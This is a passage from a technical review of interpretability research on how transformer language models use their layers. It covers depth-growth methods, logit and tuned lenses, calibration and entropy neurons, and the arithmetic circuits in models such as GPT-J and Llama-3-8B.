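In *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?*, Kapl, Angelis and colleagues (2025) did not find that LayerNorm Scaling improved the use of depth. Their models with scaling settled on their final predictions earlier than ordinary models and had lower depth scores. One possible reason is that the method shrinks the outputs of late layers as well as the stream. In the simple model of independent updates, the output of layer 32 is about 18% as long as the stream without scaling and 9% with it.

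Kapl and colleagues had more success with growing a model during training. They started with a few layers and repeatedly inserted copies of the middle ones. MIDAS, an existing method, copies a fixed block of four layers, while their variant, LIDAS, copies the four layers around the exact middle. The table gives results for models with 1.7 billion parameters.

| Training method | Loss on new text | School maths problems | Simple reasoning tasks |
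|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.96 | 13.8% | 34.8% |
| LayerNorm Scaling | 1.97 | 11.0% | 44.4% |
| MIDAS | 1.97 | 16.1% | 40.9% |
| LIDAS | 1.96 | 18.6% | 47.3% |

On one reasoning task, the ordinary model came close to its final accuracy by layer 18, while the grown models kept improving up to the last layer. Skipping late layers also hurt the grown models more than the ordinary one. All of these models are pre-norm, so the role of late layers depends partly on how training proceeds, and the growth of the residual stream does not force that role to be minor.

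The grown models did better on reasoning but had about the same loss on ordinary text, so greater use of late layers did not make average predictions more accurate. In the table, LayerNorm Scaling raised the score on simple reasoning tasks by almost 10 points, which conflicts with Kapl and colleagues' statement that its gains disappear at this size.

Several remedies have limits in very deep models. *LayerRoPE* (2026) trained networks with up to 512 layers. Ordinary pre-norm models stopped improving after 256 layers and got worse at 512, while LayerNorm Scaling got worse beyond 96. DeepNet, an older design, improved with each increase in depth, but *LayerRoPE*'s method of widening the residual stream reached a lower loss. In much shallower models, *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) varied only the number of layers, from 12 to 32, and found that layers in the deeper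 models were less useful and more interchangeable. It proposes sparsity, in which only part of the network is active at a time, as a remedy.

### Measuring what layers compute together

Robustness to deletion could mean that a trained transformer is a stack of nearly independent refinements. Kim and Lim (2026), in *Functional Depth Is Learned*, tested this by isolating what layers produce only in combination. If g₁(h) and g₂(h) are the outputs that two layers produce from the same input h, their joint contribution is

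g₂(h + g₁(h)) − g₂(h)

This is the change in the second layer's output caused by the first. It is zero if the second layer's output is the same with or without the first. For larger groups of layers, the researchers subtracted everything smaller groups could explain, then compared the remainder with the length of the last layer's output.

In Pythia-6.9B, this ratio rose during training from 0.30 to 0.54 for neighbouring pairs and from 0.02 to 1.40 for groups of six. It rose in all seven models at every group size tested. The ratio can exceed 1 because it compares two lengths rather than measuring a share of the output. Subtracting the joint contribution from the stream also raised prediction error more than subtracting a random vector of the same length, but this is a lenient comparison because a random direction is unlikely to have much effect on the model.

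These results count against the view that every layer makes a small, separate adjustment. The late layers could still work independently, because in Pythia-410M the joint computation became concentrated early in the stack, just after the first layers. Larger groups are harder to interpret, since computing their joint contribution means running layers on inputs that lack the contributions of several preceding layers.

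### Model size and reasoning training

Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, use "effective depth" for the layer at which a model appears to switch from building features to refining its prediction. They compared Qwen2.5 models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters to versions that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on long written reasoning. One measure of effective depth is the layer where the cosine between layer outputs and the residual stream turns positive. Another is the layer where the logit lens's top five tokens first overlap with the final top five by more than 30%. The table gives both for GSM8K, as a percentage of the model's depth.

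| Parameters | Cosine, base model | Cosine, reasoning model | Overlap, base model | Overlap, reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 61% | 61% | 86% | 86% |
| 7 billion | 43% | 61% | 89% | 93% |
| 14 billion | 65% | 65% | 96% | 94% |
| 32 billion | 73% | 67% | 94% | 92% |

Neither reasoning training nor harder tasks consistently moved the transition deeper. The tasks ranged from everyday sentence completion to a high-school mathematics contest. Hu and colleagues conclude that reasoning models gain from writing longer solutions rather than from deeper computation for each token. This fits the small effect of fine-tuning in Llama 3.2 3B, but it doesn't rule out a larger effect from training a model to reason from the start.

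The two measures place the start of refinement at different depths. If the leading candidates start to match the final ones only at around 90% of the depth, the layers between 60% and 90% are still choosing candidates, which fits the four-stage account better than claim (c). However, the plain logit lens can make this match appear later than it really occurs. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their measures are unstable. A third measure, based on the whole predicted distribution, places the transition of the smallest reasoning model at layer 1 on GSM8K but at layers 20 and 24 on the other two tasks.

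### Protein models

Transformers trained on proteins offer a test outside human language. They predict amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, from a vocabulary of about 20. *From Words to Amino Acids* (Siji, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues, 2026) examined 26 models from seven families. Some predict the next amino acid, while others fill in missing ones using the sequence on both sides.

In most families, skipping late layers at some positions had little effect on computation at other positions, and this pattern was usually clearer in larger models. A tuned lens showed that the most probable amino acid often stayed the same through much of the layer stack while its probability kept changing. This supports claim (c) fairly directly, though a model with only 20 possible outputs has fewer close alternatives than one with tens of thousands of tokens.

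Siji and colleagues also used the output of each layer to predict the effects of mutations in 217 laboratory datasets. Most large models gained little from their last layers. ESM3, which accepts both a protein's sequence and its three-dimensional structure, was an exception, and its predictions barely improved until after the first 60% of its layers. Its representations of sequence and structure stayed very similar through those early layers, then diverged. The researchers suggest that the early layers bring the two kinds of input into a common form before the main computation begins. ProGen3, which uses a mixture of experts, improved more steadily with depth than its predecessor ProGen2, and its late layers did not become less influential in larger versions.

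## Reading predictions and confidence layer by layer

If late layers adjust only confidence or magnitude, as claim (c) holds, the token ranked first in the middle of the stack should usually still rank first at the end. In protein models, the top-ranked amino acid often stayed the same. In language models, how early the top-ranked token settles depends on the kind of token, and the measured point also depends on how accurately researchers can read an unfinished prediction.

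### What the logit lens gets wrong

The logit lens treats an intermediate state as if it were in the final layer's format. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, which has 32 layers, it produces no interpretable predictions before layer 21. In more than half the layers of BLOOM and OPT-125M, its top prediction is often the current input token.

In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose and colleagues measured the bias by averaging the lens's probabilities over many texts and comparing them with the final layer's averages. These averages differed by 4 to 5 bits in most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B. By the same measure, the final predictions of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B differed by only 0.0068 bits.

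This bias is a problem if we read the layers as steps in updating a belief. A forecaster who uses evidence correctly cannot predict which way their estimate will move, because they would already have adjusted the estimate to match. If the plain lens gives "the" too little probability at layer 10 in nearly every text, the later rise comes at least partly from the lens becoming more accurate.

The tuned lens corrects the state h before decoding it:

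TunedLens(h) = LogitLens(Ah + b)

For each layer, researchers train a matrix A and a vector b to match the model's final prediction while the model stays fixed. The vector b replaces the average contribution of the layers that the lens skips, and A translates between the layers' formats. A correction trained for one layer usually works almost as well on neighbouring layers, so the format seems to change gradually.

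Belrose and colleagues also tested whether the lens relies on features that the model uses. They found the directions that most influenced the lens's output and removed them from the model's states. Removing them tended to have an unusually large effect on the model's output too.

### Early guesses

*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* applied the tuned lens to GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B as they continued Wikipedia passages cut off at random points. In Pythia-6.9B, the top prediction was one of the ten most common tokens more than 75% of the time at the first layer, compared with 33% at the last. By the last layer, the model had replaced about 80% of these common first guesses and nearly all the rarer ones. The study calls this process "guess-then-refine".

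Refinement in this sense replaces content as well as adjusting magnitude. But the 80% figure is weak evidence about claim (c), which concerns later layers. It is also close to what a lens with no information would produce. The ten most common tokens make up a third of the final predictions, so a lens that always predicted the same one of them would be wrong at least two-thirds of the time.

The first guesses may come from the tuned lens rather than the model. When a state contains little information, the lens does best by giving every token its average probability, so common tokens rank highest. The study found that the tuned lens's average probabilities matched the final layer's, as this explanation predicts.

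The researchers also trained a lens with the weight of "the" in the training loss reduced a thousandfold, and "the" was still the second most frequent prediction in early layers. This is evidence against the explanation that the loss simply favours common tokens, but it doesn't show whether the model itself predicts "the" in those layers or the lens supplies it where the model has no prediction yet.

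### How late the leading token settles

The same study provides better evidence on claim (c) by tracking the layer at which the model's final prediction first becomes the top-ranked token. The table gives the average layer for two 32-layer models.

| Token predicted | Pythia-6.9B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Determiners, such as "the" | about 5 | about 5 |
| Nouns, verbs and adjectives | about 20 | about 20 |
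| Answer to a factual question, one token long | 15 | 20 |
| First token of a longer factual answer | 25 | 25 |

Once the model has produced the first token of a longer answer, the remaining tokens settle in earlier layers. For three-token answers in Pythia-6.9B, such as "New York City", the first, second and third tokens settle at about layers 27, 20 and 12 on average. These results contradict claim (c) for many factual answers, because the eventual answer becomes the top prediction only in the last quarter of the layers. For determiners, nearly all the layers could be adjusting only confidence.

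A token can rank first at one layer, drop, and rank first again later, so the researchers also recorded the last layer at which it reached each rank. The results were similar. The difference between short and long answers is less robust, since the first token of a longer answer needed more layers than a one-token answer only when the model recalled the correct fact.

Using the tuned lens, Belrose and colleagues also found that the model tends to classify examples in later layers if they took many training steps to learn.

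On multiple-choice questions, the first half of the layers moves the valid options, such as A, B, C and D, to the top ranks, and the second half determines which one ranks first. In Pythia-6.9B, the leading option kept changing on MMLU, with a bias towards A in the middle layers. If the model can rarely identify the right answer, some of this switching may come from near-ties between options. On a sentiment task, "positive" led on average until the last layer.

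The researchers confirmed the two steps without a lens. They took the final position's activation from a sentiment question and inserted it at the same layer while the model processed an MMLU question. The model still answered with a letter after an early insertion, but answered "positive" or "negative" after a late one. Later layers could still attend to the MMLU options but did not restore them as answers, which fits claim (a), that routing settles early in depth.

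The tuned lens predicted the depth of this change in three of the four models. It failed in Llama 3 8B, where "neutral" ranked among the leading candidates for sentiment even though it was not an option.

### Confidence after accuracy has levelled off

Claim (c) would gain support if late layers improved a model's calibration without changing its answers. Joshi, Ahmad and Modi (2025), in *Calibration Across Layers*, looked for this in four 32-layer models, using the plain logit lens and mainly MMLU questions. They judged calibration by comparing the models' confidence with how often their answers were correct.

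They measured expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence, weighted by group size. Suppose a model gives 100 answers at 90% confidence and gets 60 right, then gives 100 at 50% confidence and gets 50 right. The gaps are 0.3 and 0, so the error is 0.15.

| Model | Accuracy starts to rise | Accuracy levels off | Calibration error rises | Calibration error falls |
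|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | layer 22 | 25–26 | 26–28 | 29–31 |
| Llama-3-8B | layer 15 | 17 | 25–28 | 28–31 |
| Mistral-7B | layer 16–17 | 24 | 24–28 | 28–31 |
| Llama-2-7B | layer 24 | 27 | 25–27 | 28–31 |

In each model, confidence first exceeds accuracy, and then the two realign over the last few layers. Joshi and colleagues call this the confidence correction phase. It is some of the most direct evidence for claim (c) in pretrained language models.

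Accuracy can stay flat across the last layers even if individual answers change. For example, if those layers corrected 50 answers and spoiled 50 others, accuracy would stay the same. Counting how many answers switch after accuracy levels off would show whether this happens.

The timing of the peak in calibration error also suggests that it may be an artifact of the plain lens. Accuracy levels off anywhere from layer 17 to layer 27, but calibration error always peaks at about layer 27 or 28, so the peak seems to depend on distance from the output rather than on when the answer emerges. Distortion by the plain lens would produce this pattern if states reach the final layer's format only in the last few layers. The overconfidence at layer 28 would then come from the decoding. A tuned lens could reduce this distortion, but it might also make earlier layers look better calibrated than they are.

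Joshi and colleagues chose the plain lens to avoid adding a trained classifier. They contrast their result with earlier work on image models, where calibration measured with trained probes was best in the middle layers and worse towards the end. The networks and the methods both differ, so either could explain the disagreement.

The phase is also hard to find outside MMLU. On tests of grammar, everyday causes, film reviews and common misconceptions, Phi-2's accuracy rose gradually until about layer 28, so there was no range of layers in which only confidence changed.

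The researchers then averaged the directions of Phi-2's last three layer updates and added a small multiple of the average to the residual stream. This improved calibration without reducing accuracy, even on subjects they had not used to find the direction. The same method gave no consistent improvement in Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B or Mistral-7B. If these models correct their confidence late, they don't share a simple mechanism for it.

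### How an entropy neuron works

A neuron here is a single entry in the middle of a feed-forward layer, whose output weights determine what it adds to the residual stream. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) found a neuron in the last layer of GPT2-medium that had almost no direct effect on any token's logit, even though its weights were among the largest in the model. Training penalises large weights, so this neuron probably does something useful.

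They proposed that it controls the entropy of the prediction through the final normalisation:

1. The neuron writes a large vector in a direction that the unembedding matrix almost ignores.
2. The residual stream becomes longer, but the part that determines the logits stays the same.
3. The final normalisation rescales the whole stream to a standard size, which shrinks that part.
4. All the differences between logits shrink by the same factor, so the probabilities become more even.

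Suppose the useful part of the residual stream has length 10 and would give two tokens logits of 2 and 0. The neuron adds a vector at right angles to that part.

| Length added by the neuron | Total length before normalisation | Logits | Probability of the first token | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 2 and 0 | 88% | 0.53 |
| 17.3 | 20 | 1 and 0 | 73% | 0.84 |
| 38.7 | 40 | 0.5 and 0 | 62% | 0.96 |

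The order of the tokens never changes, because every logit shrinks in proportion. This is claim (c) in its purest form.

When Gurnee and colleagues fixed the neuron at higher values, entropy rose sharply while the rank of the correct token barely changed. They also found a neuron in the layer below that writes in nearly the opposite direction and lowers entropy. But forcing a neuron to a value does not show how the model normally uses it. In some cases, raising the first neuron's activation also lowered entropy.

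Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, tested the mechanism on ordinary text. They replaced a neuron's activation with its average and measured the change in loss, then repeated the test with the normalisation's scaling factor held constant. For 100 random neurons in GPT-2 Small, the loss changed by about the same amount in both tests. For six entropy neurons, it changed much less when the scaling factor was held constant.

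In GPT-2 Small, LLaMA2 7B and Phi-2, about 80% of the entropy neurons' effect came from this rescaling, compared with only 30% to 40% in Pythia and Gemma. Dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of the network, may explain the difference. A version of Pythia 160M trained with dropout had more directions that the unembedding maps to nearly zero than one trained without it.

### When lower confidence pays

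Flattening a prediction hedges against error. In the two-token example, reducing 88% to 73% raises the loss by 0.19 nats if the first token is right and lowers it by 0.81 nats if the first token is wrong. Hedging therefore lowers the average loss when the first token is wrong more than about 19% of the time. Stolfo and colleagues observed this tradeoff in GPT-2 Small, where the strongest entropy neuron slightly raised the loss on correct predictions but limited the loss when the model was confidently wrong.

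When GPT-2 Small read 100 tokens followed by an exact copy, it became very confident in its predictions during the copy. Holding this neuron at or below its usual level during the copy reduced the entropy of those predictions by up to a further 70%, so the neuron normally restrains this confidence.

The researchers then forced three induction heads, which detect repeated text, to attend only to the first token. The neuron's activity fell almost to its level during the first copy of the text. Attention in layers 5 and 6 of this 12-layer model thus helps determine how much a neuron in the last layer lowers confidence.

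This order of events fits the frame–precision account, but the last step depends on a feed-forward neuron and the final normalisation, not on attention values. Final normalisation also set the strength of the posterior in Mohammadpour and Franke's small model.

Other late neurons adjust confidence in ways that can change the top prediction. Stolfo and colleagues found token frequency neurons, which move each token's logit up or down in proportion to the logarithm of the token's frequency. When the model's prediction is uncertain, these neurons can bring it closer to the overall frequencies of tokens. They can change the top prediction because they move the logits of common and rare tokens by different amounts.

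Suppression neurons have a similar mixed effect. For example, Gurnee and colleagues found that a neuron that lowers the logits of years activates far more often when the next token is a year. They suggest that such neurons respond when a year is plausible but uncertain, and that many of them together produce a better-calibrated estimate.

Entropy neurons probably explain only part of the late correction that Joshi and colleagues report. Stolfo and colleagues studied neurons in the final layer, but the calibration error starts to fall two or three layers earlier.

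Joshi and colleagues tried to test the role of the ignored directions by removing the smallest 5% to 15% of the unembedding matrix's components. Calibration improved slightly in some cases and worsened slightly in others, which they read as a sign of a small supporting role. But an entropy neuron does not act through those components. Even if the unembedding ignores a direction completely, a vector along it still lengthens the residual stream, so normalization shrinks everything else. The test therefore leaves the neurons' main mechanism intact.

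### Which late changes alter the answer

Haim and McNamee (2026), in *Depth-Wise Emergence of Prediction-Centric Geometry in Large Language Models*, asked which properties of the late residual stream determine the predicted token. They posed 144 questions, such as "What month comes four months after May?", to Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B, which answered 95%, 85% and 70% correctly, respectively.

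At each layer, the researchers shifted the state at either a word in the question or the last position towards the average state for a different month or interval. Shifts at the question's words affected the answer in roughly the first two-thirds of the layers, while shifts at the last position were most effective in the final third. The late layers apparently no longer depended on the month or interval words, which supports claim (a) on this task.

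They then separated the direction of the last position's vector from its length. Changing only the direction in the final third of the layers changed the model's preference between months, while changing only the length had no effect at any layer. The direction in late layers therefore causally affects the prediction, whereas Aggarwal and colleagues found little effect on calibration when they removed the entropy direction from Pythia-410M's values.

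Haim and McNamee suggest that the length of the residual stream vector acts like a temperature, making the prediction sharper or flatter. Their formula leaves out the final normalisation, which removes this length just before the logits. That alone could explain why changing the length had no effect at the last layer. An entropy neuron still has an effect because it lengthens the stream along one direction, which changes the direction of the whole vector.

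Replacing only the direction of a word's vector in the question failed at every layer, although shifting the whole vector worked in early layers. This remains puzzling because each sublayer normalises its input, so direction should carry most of the information it receives.

These experiments show that the answer is present in the late layers and can be changed, but they don't show that the models themselves revise it there. They also compared only the 12 months, so the result is limited to choices within a known set of candidates.

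### Mapping uncertainty to an output

Information about whether an answer is right can be present well before the last layers. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) trained probes on a 36-layer forecasting model to predict whether its final forecast would be correct. The probes worked best at layers 19 to 24. Even before the model had written any reasoning, they ranked a correct forecast above an incorrect one about 76% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Some probes ranked forecasts well but were persistently overconfident, so good ranking does not guarantee calibrated probabilities.

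Later layers may not pass on all of this information. *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories* summarises how feed-forward updates accumulate, reinforce or reverse one another across depth. A simple probe using these summaries was better than the model's top probability at deciding when to withhold an answer, especially in poorly calibrated models.

*LayerLens*, a university project report, finds that the path of a token's rank across layers predicts errors slightly better than the final probability does. Tokens whose rank dropped only in the final quarter of the layers were wrong 86.1% of the time.

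Answers can also begin to change in earlier layers. *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) compares models before and after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The two versions' layers differ little when they give the same answer, but when they disagree, the difference rises sharply at an intermediate layer. This fits a division of labour in which the middle layers determine the answer, at least for disagreements that post-training causes.

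A model can also state its confidence in words or digits. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, trained a model to do this with a reward of 2p − p² for a correct answer and −p² for a wrong one, where p is the stated confidence. If the answer has a probability q of being right, the expected reward is

q(2p − p²) − (1 − q)p² = 2pq − p²

The average score is highest when the stated confidence equals the chance of being right (p = q). With a 30% chance of being right, stating 30% scores 0.09 on average, while stating 90% scores −0.27.

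Training reduced the calibration error from 0.383 to 0.049, while accuracy rose slightly from 34.5% to 35.8%. Guo and colleagues applied the logit lens at the position where the model writes its confidence. Before training, the late layers favoured high numbers for both right and wrong answers. Afterwards, they shifted towards low numbers for many wrong answers. Training left the overall geometry of the model's internal states largely unchanged.

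The researchers conclude that the model already contained a signal of its reliability and that training improved the late mapping from that signal to a stated number. The small change in geometry supports this. The evidence that the mapping happens late is weaker, because it comes from the plain lens.

Stated confidence also differs from the usual measure, a token's probability, because it depends on which token the model predicts. A late layer that replaces a 9 with a 3 makes the model's stated confidence more accurate by changing the predicted token.

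## Tasks whose answer is a number

For a question such as 36 + 59, precision literally means how close the model's number is to the correct one. An answer can have the right size and the wrong last digit, or the reverse, so researchers can use arithmetic to find which layers and sublayers supply the size and which supply the last digit. In most of the models discussed here, a number of up to three digits is a single token, and the model has to produce the whole answer in one pass through its layers, without writing out any steps.

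### From the numbers to the last position

Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023), in *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, followed numbers through GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters and 28 layers. They asked questions such as "What is the product of 11 and 17?" and patched in the output of one sublayer at one position from a question with different numbers. Three kinds of component had the largest effect on the answer:

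- the first feed-forward layer, at the tokens of the two numbers
- attention in layers 11 to 18, at the last position
- feed-forward layers around layer 20, at the last position

A second version of the test used pairs of questions with the same answer, such as 25 + 7 and 14 + 18, to distinguish components that carry the numbers in the question from those that carry the result. If a component carries the numbers, patching it should still disturb the answer, because 25 may now combine with 18. If it carries the result, patching replaces 32 with 32 and changes nothing. The effect of attention stayed about the same and peaked at layer 13, but the effect of feed-forward layers 19 and 20 largely disappeared. This is good evidence that attention brings the numbers to the last position and that feed-forward layers then compute the result. Three other models, with up to 7 billion parameters, showed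 the same pattern.

The late computation can also develop during training. The late feed-forward effect on three-number questions emerged in Pythia 2.8B only when Stolfo and colleagues fine-tuned the model on them, which brought its accuracy to about 40%.

Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025), in *All for One*, tested how little transfer between positions a model needs. They altered Llama-3-8B, whose layers run from 0 to 31, while it solved problems of the form A + B + C:

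1. For layers 0 to 14, they replaced each token's vector with its average over other problems of the same form. The average preserved the token itself and the type of problem but erased the other numbers.
2. In layers 15 and 16, only the last position could read the other tokens.
3. From layer 17 on, the last position could attend only to itself and to the first token of the text.

The altered model still solved 99.5% of the problems the intact model got right. On this task, the last 15 layers needed no further information from the numbers' positions, which strongly supports claim (a), that routing settles early in depth. "Early" here means the middle of the stack, because the model didn't need any exchange between tokens before that point.

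Claim (c), that late layers adjust confidence or magnitude more than content, has less support here. The logit lens shows the correct answer clearly only from about layer 24. If the lens is roughly accurate, the layers after the transfer compute the sum itself.

Very few heads perform the transfer. When the researchers kept only five of the 64 heads in layers 15 and 16, accuracy was still 95.5%. Three of these heads attended to the first, second and third number respectively.

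The same alterations had very different effects on other prompts.

| Prompt given to Llama-3-8B | Share of the intact model's correct answers that remained |
|---|---|
| A + B + C | 99.5% |
| A − B | 98.7% |
| A + B | 85.4% |
| A × B | 71.0% |
| "The sum of A and B is" | 100% |
| A word problem about two people's cookies | 0.5% |
| A Python program that prints a + b | 0.1% |

Word problems and programs probably fail because their tokens have to exchange information before layer 15, for example to connect a variable with its value. These failures don't show that late layers have to return to the numbers. Even for simple sums, the older models Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J needed a longer transfer of seven or eight layers, and their altered versions kept only 44% to 79% of the correct answers.

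Mamidanna and colleagues always allowed attention to the first token, which acts as an attention sink, because blocking it severely hurt performance. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz skipped late attention entirely, and losing the sink in those layers could help explain why Llemma's arithmetic collapsed.

### Rough size and exact digits

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, looked at what each kind of sublayer contributes to a sum. They fine-tuned GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, to add two numbers of up to 260, and it solved 99.74% of new problems. They then used the unembedding matrix to turn each sublayer's output into a score for every possible answer, and split these scores into waves. A wave with period T that peaks at s gives the number r the score

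cos(2π(r − s) / T)

A wave with period T is highest at the answer, s, and at every number that differs from s by a multiple of T. A wave with period 2 separates even numbers from odd ones, and one with period 10 picks out numbers with the same last digit as s. A wave with period 520 has a single broad peak, so it shows only the approximate size of the answer.

For 15 + 93, the correct answer is 108. In this simplified example, three waves of equal height all peak there.

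| Number | Period 520 | Period 10 | Period 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 106 | 1.000 | 0.309 | 1 | 2.309 |
| 107 | 1.000 | 0.809 | −1 | 0.809 |
| 108 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1 | 3.000 |
| 118 | 0.993 | 1.000 | 1 | 2.993 |

The short waves clearly separate 108 from its neighbours, but only the broad wave separates it from 118, and by very little. If the broad wave peaked at 114 instead, the model would answer 118, an error of exactly 10. Pretrained models often make this kind of mistake. When GPT-J and Phi-2 added numbers after seeing four examples in the prompt, 93% of GPT-J's errors and 73% of Phi-2's were multiples of 10.

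The researchers then removed either the long waves or the short ones (periods of about 10 or less) from the outputs of the fine-tuned model's sublayers. The table shows the model's accuracy after each removal.

| Waves removed | From attention | From feed-forward layers | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long waves (rough size) | 99.1% | 35.9% | 5.9% |
| Short waves (exact digits) | 78.4% | 98.1% | 27.1% |

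Feed-forward layers supply most of the information about size. When their long waves were removed, the model's answers were off by amounts such as 10, 50 or 100, but the last digit was still right. Attention supplies more of the exact information, and removing its short waves caused errors smaller than 6. The division is only partial, because accuracy fell much further when both kinds of sublayer lost their short waves.

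This result conflicts with a simple version of the frame–precision account, in which attention only selects sources and later computation makes the answer exact. It fits better with the account's claim about values. The filter acts on the output of attention, so the exact digits could come from the value pathway.

Some of this exact information is available before the first layer. Zhou and colleagues found waves with periods of 2, 2.5, 5 and 10 in the embeddings of number tokens in pretrained models. When they trained GPT-2 small on addition from random weights, it reached 54% accuracy. With fixed, pretrained number embeddings, it reached 100%.

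### Many neurons with simple rules

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined individual feed-forward neurons in four models. In Llama-3-8B, about 200 neurons (1.5%) in each middle or late layer accounted for most of the performance on a given operation. The researchers matched 91% of these neurons to simple rules.

To compute 226 − 68, for example, the model uses a neuron in layer 24 that is active when the answer to a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and that raises the logits of the numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to patterns such as an even first number. The model answers 158 because the neurons' small contributions add up to more for 158 than for any other number. The researchers call this a "bag of heuristics".

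Switching off all the neurons that followed one rule lowered accuracy by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, on problems to which the rule applied, and by less on other problems. The model therefore doesn't depend on any single rule.

The neurons' combined effect can also be too weak. Problems that the model got wrong had more matching neurons on average than problems it got right, but those neurons raised the correct answer's logit slightly less in total. Here the size of the neurons' effect determines which answer the model gives, so claim (c) cannot separate magnitude from content.

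In Pythia-6.9B, these neurons developed gradually between training steps 23,000 and 143,000. At each checkpoint, the neurons that survived to the end accounted for 79% of the heuristics' effect on average. The gradual growth fits the idea that content keeps improving through much of training. But Nikankin and colleagues did not track whether attention had already settled, so the result covers only half of claim (b), that routing settles early in training.

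They also trained linear probes to read the answer from Llama-3-8B's residual stream. The probes became accurate at the last position from layer 16, about eight layers before the logit lens clearly shows the answer. For addition, though, the probe may do some of the work itself. If the stream holds two numbers a and b as separate quantities, a linear classifier can give each candidate r the score

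2r(a + b) − r²

which is highest when r = a + b. A probe can therefore find the sum before the model has added the numbers.

### Adding 36 and 59

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two-digit numbers. They approximated its feed-forward layers with a large set of features, each of which responds to a recognisable pattern, and followed the influence of these features on one another. For 36 + 59, they found two main paths:

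- **Rough size:** features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 activate a feature for sums near 92.
- **Last digit:** features for numbers ending in 6 and 9 activate a feature for sums ending in 5.

Together, "near 92" and "ends in 5" give 95. The "near 92" estimate can be inaccurate, since any number between 90 and 100 is closer to 95 than to 85 or 105.

An intervention confirmed that the last-digit path affects the output. The feature for 6 + 9 is also active when the model completes certain academic citations, in which the publication year follows from the volume number and the year the journal began. When the researchers replaced that feature with the one for 9 + 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. But their tracing method takes the attention patterns as given, so it doesn't explain how the model selects the numbers to add.

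Two parallel paths compute the last digit of a sum and estimate its size. Neither path needs the other's result, because the last digit doesn't depend on the tens and the estimate doesn't require the exact last digit. Almost no features represent the complete answer until the last layers. In late refinement, by contrast, later layers would make a rough answer from earlier layers more exact.

Logit-lens results from other models look more sequential, with an approximate answer appearing before the exact one. Between layers 20 and 30 of the fine-tuned GPT-2 XL, the top-ranked number was often within 10 of the correct answer but rarely equal to it. This order is partly built into the measure, because every exact answer is also within 10. A better test would compare the depth at which the number's approximate size becomes correct with the depth at which its last digit becomes correct, even if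 the other digits are wrong.

*Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2026) applied the lens after every sublayer of the 44-layer GPT-NeoX-20B. In nearly half the problems, each of the two numbers being added ranked first after attention in at least one layer, on average around layer 21. Neither appeared among the top predictions after a feed-forward layer. The lens's estimate moved much closer to the correct answer at layer 28, but for larger sums the correct number appeared only around layers 35 to 40 and became a confident prediction only in the last layer. When the numbers and the sum were all below 100, the answer usually ranked first by layers 32 to 34. The late layers therefore determine more of the answer when the sum is harder, which counts against claim (c).

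The lens can show information many layers after attention has routed it. It shows the plus sign after attention in layer 37 in 98% of problems. But when Baeumel and colleagues replaced the output of attention in layer 14 with its output from a subtraction problem, the probability of the correct sum fell by more than 30%, so at least some information about the operation had arrived more than 20 layers earlier.

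They found the same broad division in GPT-NeoX-20B as in GPT-J, with attention moving the numbers and feed-forward layers combining them. It was absent in the un-fine-tuned GPT-2 XL, which is poor at arithmetic. They link the division to arithmetic skill, but GPT-NeoX-20B is also about 13 times larger than GPT-2 XL, and two models are too few to tell whether skill or size explains the difference.

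### A quotient that the output does not read

A model can contain a useful intermediate result without using it. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, tested this with a task that has an obvious sequence of steps. Given a number N, a base B and a digit position D, the model has to find one digit of N in base B:

digit = ⌊N / Bᴰ⌋ mod B

The brackets mean rounding down, and "mod B" means the remainder after division by B. For N = 255, B = 10 and D = 1, the quotient is 25.5. Rounding down gives 25, and the remainder after dividing by 10 is 5, the tens digit of 255.

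Three ten-layer transformers trained on the task solved 99.83% of test problems on average. Linear probes at the token for D recovered the quotient at layer 2 with an R² of 0.96, where 1 is a perfect fit. This is consistent with the model calculating the quotient there and sending it to the output, but does not establish that it does.

To test this, the researchers replaced the keys and values that the output positions read from the D token with those from another problem, the donor. If this route carried the quotient, a donor with N = 265, whose quotient is 26.5, should change the example's answer from 5 to 6.

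| What differed in the donor problem | Original answer | Donor's answer |
|---|---|---|
| N only | 100% | 0% |
| B only | 100% | 0% |
| D only | 0% | 99.84% |

The answer followed the donor only when D differed, so this route carries the requested digit position to the output positions, not the quotient. A search for the most important attention connections found that N, B and D reach the output positions mostly by separate routes, and the model combines them there.

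Information from D reaches the output positions early. Blocking the output positions' attention to D in layers 4 to 9 left accuracy at 99.75%, while blocking it in layers 1 to 9 reduced accuracy to 35%. This fits claim (a) for one of the three inputs. The late combination suggests that later layers compute the content of the answer.

Darade and Thorat did not determine how the output positions combine the inputs, so the model may still calculate a quotient there. Their results show that a successful probe can prove little, since the quotient was already fairly easy to read from networks with random weights.

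### Attention as a step of regression

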